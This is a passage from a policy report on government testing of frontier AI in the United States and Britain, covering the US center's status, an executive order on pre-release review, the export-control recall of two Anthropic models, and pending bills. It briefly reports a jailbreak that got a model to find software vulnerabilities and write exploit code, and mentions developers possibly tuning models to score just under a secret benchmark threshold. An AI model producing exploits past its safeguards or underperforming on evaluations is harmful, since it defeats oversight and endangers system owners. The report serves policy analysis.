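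It is a coordinating group and appears to have no testing staff of its own, so CAISSI could be useful to it. But no public document seems to put CAISSI under the group's authority, and the group's four named leaders do not include Kratsios and Cairncross, to whom the three CAISSI officials would report. A worrying test result might therefore go to Lutnick through NIST, to Kratsios and Cairncross, or to Clayton, and it is unclear who would have to decide what to do. In November the Justice Department added a Super Intelligence Task Force, which works with Clayton against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its work is law enforcement and does not include testing models for safety.

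Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to handle in secret. He worries that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is justified for some tests, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. That danger does not justify withholding every finding about American models, because the center's report on GLM-5.2 discussed cyber and biological risks without publishing the sensitive questions.

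### Skills kept, independence reduced

Two sources familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. The October guidance drew on that experience. CAISI had also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, according to NIST's news list. On Carpenter's account, this sort of practical dependence gives outsiders a reason to defend an office. The record was an encouraging sign that the government could keep a skilled testing team through a change of president, at least until the departures of 2026.

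The center's record on influence is much worse. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on them in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities. But Transformer found that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI played only a marginal part. This was partly because the government never gave the center the power to block a release or order a change. Unless it could persuade another agency to act, the main thing it could do with a finding was publish it.

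Losing that outlet therefore hurts CAISSI more than it would hurt a regulator. Insurers cannot price policies using results they have not seen, and legislators cannot easily judge whether the staff deserve more authority. The center's most visible defenders in 2026 were House science committee members from both parties and OpenAI, which asked the government to give the center more money and responsibility. OpenAI's support is useful but awkward, because the center tests OpenAI's models. The successful agencies Carpenter studied had a wider range of supporters, which an office that works mostly in private will find hard to build.

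Critics also fear that officials close to the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, though the Associated Press, which reports this fear, reports no known case. The evidence of political control concerns leadership and publication. The White House removed one director within days, and officials there reportedly decided what the center could release. Because no statute sets out its duties, the center has few ways to resist such instructions.

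Moving closer to Trump could plausibly help the center. Some people told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and the White House official who spoke to The Information said the center's leaders needed to move because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The export-control decision supports this view. If the president's advisers make the important decisions, a technical expert who works beside them may have more influence than one who writes careful reports at NIST.

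But that influence would depend on a few personal relationships, and it could end when Kratsios, Cairncross or the president leaves. The move might also separate the center's most senior people from the engineers they lead, since the reported plan covers three officials and not the testing staff. More funding is harder to promise, because Congress sets the appropriation. The White House can ask for an increase, and Kratsios had already told the House in July that the center needed one, three months before anyone reported the plan to move its officials.

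## Voluntary pre-release testing in the United States and whether it became an obligation

The center can test an unreleased American model only if the developer hands it over. In 2023 leading developers made their first promises about pre-release safety, and by May 2026 five of them had signed testing agreements with the government. In June 2026 the government took one company's newest models off the market and delayed another's. No statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing, but it is now much less clear that a leading company could refuse.

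### Pledges and agreements

In July 2023 the White House brokered voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The group, which included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to make sure its products were safe before releasing them, according to AP's *AI companies pledge to develop technology safely at AI summit*. The pledge gave no government office a right to examine a model, and a company that broke it risked little beyond embarrassment. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not reduce its most extreme risks, which they would measure themselves.

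The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with NIST in August 2024 were more specific. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST was to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. But the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover the other frontier developers. No published government document suggests that NIST could go to court if a company withheld a model.

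Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the voluntary pre-release testing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* gives national security as the purpose of the access. The Commerce Department took down its notice of these agreements, but nobody announced that the agreements had ended, and companies can still share their models without the notice. The removal does suggest that the government felt little obligation to tell the public about the arrangement.

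### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, set out a common procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities, where previously each developer had its own agreement. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests and a threshold, and to design a voluntary framework around it. Under the White House text, the procedure has four steps:

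1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using the classified benchmark and after consulting other security and science officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

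Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow it exactly and still wait much longer than a month to reach ordinary customers.

An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days in advance, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The law-firm analysis on Mondaq treats the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The same disagreement may explain why the clause after the procedure states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

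That clause offers developers less protection than it seems to. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 45 days could not sue to enforce the order's 30-day limit.

The order was a mixed result for the center. It made government testing a presidential priority, but gave the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to NIST. It also relied on existing appropriations, so the agencies had to take on the new work within their current budgets. In July, Transformer wrote that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" part in the framework. The order does not mention the center, so that role would have to come through the agencies' own arrangements.

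A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, and officials reviewed it with companies the next day. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish the framework and that the order did not require publication.

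The document was still unpublished on September 9, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies involved were relying on memory. Officials had shown them the final version at the August meeting but had not let them scan or photograph it. Sources said it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government and who would review a model. One source summed up the officials' definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The document is hard to treat as a source of obligations when the companies that agreed to it cannot reread it.

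### The recall of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an older law against two models that were already on the market.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

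The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge it.

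Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS, the export-control agency, privately tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that covers goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither gives BIS a general power to test AI models or approve their release.

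Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export, which is doubtful. Export rules cover the release of technology or source code to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a person who types a question into Fable never sees its source code or weights. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies read as excluding remote use of software from the rules. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

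The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can extract much of what makes a model valuable, using a model becomes harder to distinguish from obtaining it. The Harvard essay replies that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The military-intelligence regulation also concerns a defined set of countries, which does not fit a letter that applied to Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on whether they were lawful.

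Lutnick signed the letter, but he was reportedly only one of the Trump advisers involved in the struggle over it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

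When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the job of the center, another part of the department. His answer is compatible with Transformer's finding that the center had little role in the decision, since the center may have assessed the model while others decided what the results justified. But Kessler was defending a contested decision, and he did not say that the center had recommended it. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If they held that view of the original safeguards on June 12, their work gave little support for a recall.

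On June 26 a second letter let selected partners use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction. The government lifted the remaining controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

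The settlement covered much more than the jailbreak. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "future models". Anthropic separately promised designated government partners earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government research. Those resources could matter a great deal to a small testing office. Lutnick also announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The order issued four weeks earlier had stopped short of requiring approval for a release.

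### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government slowed the release of OpenAI's next model without issuing a legal order. Two White House offices, Cairncross's on cybersecurity and Kratsios's on science and technology, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

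OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to allow only about 20 at first. The limited preview began on June 26. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, citing Axios, reports that the center then ran further tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The Commerce Department approved a wider release, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

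Transformer describes the center as peripheral to this decision too. The center seems to have had no say over whether to delay the model, but it ran its tests between the request and the approval, so officials apparently wanted the tests done before they allowed the release.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was voluntary in that OpenAI had received no directive, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. The order's procedure was still voluntary, but Kessler, who headed the enforcement agency BIS, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if companies did not follow it.

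### The White House accord

The next agreement relied much less on government testing. On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, described in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep AI systems from breaking into other systems.

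None of these four layers involves giving a model to the government. The company hires the outside auditor, and the published descriptions of the accord mention no government license or standard required of the auditor. The signatories also differ from the companies that agreed to testing. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had signed a testing agreement in May. Meta signed the accord but was not part of the testing agreements announced in 2024 and May 2026.

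Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the group had agreed on a way to ensure companies carried out the accord. The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

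Officials and the companies set dates on December 3, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

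The accord is easier to check than the 2023 pledge because it sets dates. A journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the quality of the audit would require access that nobody outside the company has been promised. The White House statement, as reported, includes no penalty for missing a date.

### Custom, pressure, contract and statute

A voluntary practice can harden into something like an obligation in four ways, and they differ in what happens to a company that refuses.

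| Kind of hardening | Why a developer complies |
|---|---|
| Custom | Its competitors take part, and refusing would look suspicious |
| Bargaining pressure | Officials could use some other power against it |
| Contract | It has made a specific promise that the government can enforce |
| Statute | The legislature requires it |

Pre-deployment testing has become customary among the leading American developers. It began with two companies in 2024, continued under a new president, and spread to three more. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, and OpenAI was already showing officials GPT-5.6 when they asked for the delay. The custom is weaker outside this group. No major developer has yet decided that testing is no longer worth the trouble, so it is unclear whether the custom would hold if one did.

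Both companies clearly faced bargaining pressure in June 2026, but they had already shared their models, so the pressure forced a delay rather than testing. The episode also shows developers that cooperating does not protect them from a recall. Companies may still conclude that staying out would be riskier, as Kessler wanted them to. Mondaq's analysis had predicted this when Trump signed the order, warning that the threat of national security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

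The pressure also has practical limits. A letter about foreign access shut Fable down for Americans only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A developer with a reliable nationality check could keep serving Americans after receiving the same letter. Export rules also exempt some widely published software, and a letter cannot retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded. Above all, BIS can act only on a model it knows about, and it never received the quarterly reports it had proposed requiring under Biden.

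There is little sign of an enforceable contract. Lutnick's June 30 letter recorded promises from Anthropic, but a court would struggle to decide whether a company had worked "diligently" with the government on future releases. If Anthropic broke those promises, Commerce's obvious response would be to bring back the export controls, which would again be bargaining pressure rather than contract enforcement. Federal agencies could create a firmer duty by making testing a condition of buying a model.

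Congress has not required pre-deployment testing, and the order's section on frontier models disclaims any such requirement. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants to make review mandatory through a bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal. The export-control statute gave Lutnick leverage, but Congress did not write it for this purpose, and a court could decide that it does not cover access to a model.

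On the evidence so far, a few leading companies can no longer easily refuse testing while this administration is in office. That change gave the center access and perhaps computing power, but no authority to make decisions. Political officials still decided when to restrict and restore the models, and the order gave the NSA the power to designate covered models.

### Fairness and speed

Many critics of the June decisions, including Anthropic, accept that the government should sometimes hold back a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Commerce has not published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic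 argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can currently prevent such jailbreaks.

The order's own procedure has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. There are also no published criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital network or small software company that doesn't get early access cannot show that officials treated it unfairly. After the GPT-5.6 delay, Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

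There are reasonable arguments for secret tests and a fast emergency power. A published cyber benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers might train their models to score just below its threshold. Fable was already available to the public, so officials who believed it was dangerous could not reasonably wait months for a new rule. Kessler also told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. These arguments do not explain why the affected company could not see written reasons, or why an independent reviewer could not examine the decision afterward. Under the federation's proposal, the benchmark would stay classified, publicly funded research centers with security clearances would check the assessments, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

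Industry mainly worries that a formal system would cause delays. OpenAI argued that government control over access keeps the best tools from users and from the people defending computer networks. Its competitors include Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Some delay already occurs without a statute. Fable was unavailable for nineteen days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for thirteen, and neither company knew at the start how long it would wait. A law could at least set a deadline and require officials to explain any extension. The federation concedes that outside assessors would add time, but considers the delay manageable because the research centers it has in mind already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts.

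But a formal review would also apply to models that officials now let through without much trouble, so the average delay could rise even if the longest delays became shorter. The increase would depend largely on staffing. If Congress made every frontier developer wait for the center's results without raising the center's budget, models would probably queue for testing, and the industry's complaint would be hard to answer.

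## Bills in Congress to write the US center into law

No statute establishes the center, so a commerce secretary could close it with a memorandum. Several bills introduced or drafted by 2026 would put frontier AI testing or oversight into law, but they would give officials very different powers. H.R. 9363 would codify the center's voluntary work without giving it power over developers. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers and license their auditors, but it would assign that work to a new office and does not mention the center.

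### H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill passed the House Science Committee unanimously on June 25, 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that vote, would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST.

The center's staff already do most of what the bill lists. The bill would have them sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, evaluate systems from rival countries and help write voluntary standards. The director would also have to publish a definition of the systems that matter for national or economic security and check whether companies were adopting the standards. The bill would usefully guarantee the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly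 to the National Security Council. The center had only a marginal part in the June 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Under this bill, officials would have had to include its director in such a process.

The bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, but a less prominent clause could matter more. Whatever a company gives the center for its work would stay confidential unless the company agreed to publication, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. For example, a developer might share internal test results showing that its next model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, then decide to release the model anyway. On a plain reading, the center could warn the National Security Council, but a regulator could not use those results to stop the release. It is less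 clear whether the clause would also cover results the center produced itself. Developers will share more if they know that regulators cannot use the information against them, but the clause would remove one of the main ways a testing office could support later rules.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress gave the center in 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but warned against an authorization that would "undermine future progress on the bill". The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have voted for the larger sum, FedScoop reported. Congress would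 still have to appropriate the money.

Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted a cap on specialist hiring. The bill lets the center appoint 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. That would help it compete for senior people, but 15 is a small number for an office supposed to test every leading developer's models as well as foreign ones.

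The commerce secretary could also study whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within the department. The study would also cover the center's powers and funding. But it is optional and has no deadline, so a secretary content with a weak center could skip it. The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

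On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have written the center into law and given it a role in supervising developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have authorized $300 million over three years. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day.

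In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. Both the preemption and the main duties on developers would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and on July 23 they introduced its safety provisions as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

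| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; normally report every quarter on risks from models used internally |
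| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across three years | Hire a licensed verification organization to assess continuously whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The quarterly reports would revive part of what BIS proposed under Biden. This time Congress would require them, so a new president could not end them by revoking an order.

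The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. If this had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing and seen the information behind the government's decision. The act would make this procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, although officials might still try to justify an export control on other grounds.

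The July bill no longer gives the center a role. It would instead assign rulemaking, licensing and incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates this position. The bill authorizes no appropriation and gives the under secretary no special hiring powers. It allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The under secretary would nonetheless have to write several sets of regulations within 180 days, with no guarantee of help from the center's staff.

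### How licensing auditors creates a regulator

The June draft would have given the center the job of licensing private auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described these auditors as more agile than a federal regulator. But an office that decides who may audit, and by what methods, ends up setting requirements for the companies being audited.

Suppose a firm applies to the center for a license and proposes to check a model's cyber safeguards by sending it openly malicious requests. The center's staff know from their work on GLM-5.2 that a model can refuse most such requests and still build exploits for a user who states no bad intent. They could withhold the license until the firm added a test for requests of that second kind. Every developer that hired the firm would then face the test, and any failure would be recorded in the government's files as a written deficiency. Developers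 would therefore have good reason to act as if the center had issued a rule on cyber safeguards, even though it had not.

The FRONTIER Act sets out this process in detail, with the under secretary as licensor. An applicant submits a plan describing its methods, and the under secretary must find every element adequate. At least every six months, the auditor sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will fix any problems, and the auditor has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. The test throughout is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure that, so the methods the licensor accepted would determine much of what the test means in practice.

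The licensor would still not be a full regulator. The fines cover failures such as not hiring an auditor, denying it access or misreporting its findings, but the act does not clearly punish a developer that reads the auditor's advice and rejects it. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary alone decides whether to act.

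Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this design to detailed technical standards in statute because auditors can change their methods as models change. That is an advantage because a test can be out of date within a year. But developers would pay the auditors, who would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Losing the license would then be one of the few serious penalties for careless work, and a licensor without skilled staff would struggle to recognize it.

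### Mandatory testing, and which department should do it

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a more direct approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Developers seem to be required only to take part in the testing, not to pass it. The department would also have to use what it learned to recommend permanent oversight to Congress, so helping to develop later rules would be part of its legal duties. The optional study in H.R. 9363 is a much weaker version of this requirement.

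The Energy Department would be a strong host for the most sensitive tests. Its national laboratories have nuclear weapons scientists, secure facilities and some of the world's largest supercomputers. Checking whether a model gives useful advice on a nuclear weapon requires people cleared to know the right answer. But Commerce already has a team, private tests and working relationships with developers. Energy would have to recruit a similar team or take over Commerce's, and specialists with better-paid offers elsewhere might not come.

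None of these bills proposes a standalone agency, which would have no industry to promote and no department head above it. Such an agency would need its own lawyers, personnel office and secure buildings before it could do much testing, and Lewis's findings give little reason to think that a separate budget would help it survive.

The choice of department seems to matter less than the terms of the statute, because the White House has reportedly intervened in the center's leadership and publications, and the energy secretary answers to the president just as the commerce secretary does. For now, Commerce is probably the better host because the staff are already there, with the Energy laboratories helping on nuclear and other classified tests. The case for moving to Energy would be stronger if the center lost most of its experienced staff.

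### Where the bills stand

In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought Congress could combine the package into one bill for a December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the package's bills had reached the House floor by September, and there seems to be no report of a floor vote since. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not appear to have received a vote in either chamber. All of these bills die when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

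Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

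A Democratic majority makes it easier to pass a stronger bill in the House, but not to enact one. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). When Trahan and Obernolte released their June draft, they wrote that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If Trahan goes ahead alone, her bill may be better but less likely to become law.

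### What codification would protect, and its price

The strongest argument for H.R. 9363 is that agencies created by statute have survived better than others in Lewis's data. Writing the center into law would also make it harder to keep the center open while abandoning its work, because Congress would have listed its duties and could demand an annual report on its budget, priorities and staffing gaps.

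But closure was a smaller problem for the center in 2026 than the loss of its director and the halt on public assessments. H.R. 9363 would not have stopped the White House from forcing out Collin Burns after four days, because it gives the director no fixed term and no protection from removal. It does let the director decide whether to publish an assessment, which would have given a determined director grounds to resist the halt. Officials who wanted assessments withheld could still appoint someone more cooperative. Requiring the center to publish at least a summary of every completed evaluation, with sensitive details removed, would protect it better than leaving publication to the director's discretion.

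Codification could also make the center's weaknesses part of the law. Legislators may be reluctant to revisit an office's powers soon after settling them, and developers could cite the ban on regulatory authority as proof that Congress had considered granting that authority and decided against it. The five-year expiry would at least force another debate, but it would also let opponents end the office by doing nothing. On balance, H.R. 9363 would still be worth passing if Congress removed or narrowed the clause on regulatory use of company information. As written, the clause would protect the testing staff but limit how later regulators could use what the staff know.

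H.R. 9363 has no preemption clause, so Congress could write the center into law without overriding state AI laws. Preemption comes in when sponsors combine the center with rules for developers, and opposition to it is strong. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two technology trade groups supported the June draft, while critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft even as a basis for talks. An AI safety group objected instead that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

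Supporters of preemption have a fair point that overlapping audits could consume effort without making any model safer. The July bill also narrowed the state laws it would displace to those on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. But the bill dropped the three-year expiry, so the states would lose these powers indefinitely.

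The timing in the July text makes this a much worse trade. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The largest companies would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first auditor with room for a client. If Congress never funded the office, or a secretary left the post empty, that requirement might never begin, and states still could not impose audits of their own. Trahan's reported revision would solve most of this by letting states keep stricter laws. Congress could instead displace each state requirement only once the matching federal one was in force, which would give companies that want a single national standard a reason to lobby for the office's budget.

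## The UK AI Security Institute: growth without a statute

The AI Security Institute is the British government's research organization for testing frontier AI. It began in 2023, examines many leading models before release and has far more money than its American counterpart. Parliament has never passed a law setting out its duties, and developers share their models with it voluntarily. Its record therefore shows how much an office can do with only money, skill and ministers' support.

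### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls them telling him that AI was developing faster than even they had expected, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. His government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce that year with an initial £100 million. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

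Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In Lewis's American data, agencies were more likely to be terminated after a change of party, but both of Britain's main parties wanted the institute.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said his department would handle those issues through other work, such as a program that supported ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He also gave the institute a new team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

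Kyle promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and this was mostly true. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's letter also kept the subject that most worries AI safety researchers, that a model could become dangerous without anyone misusing it. The AI Security Institute's website still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether people could control one that did not, and how AI might manipulate people's views. Researchers on discrimination did lose out, because a grant program is unlikely to give them early access to unreleased models. But Kyle did not tell the institute to promote British industry or resist foreign regulation, whereas the US government gave its own center similar instructions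 four months later.

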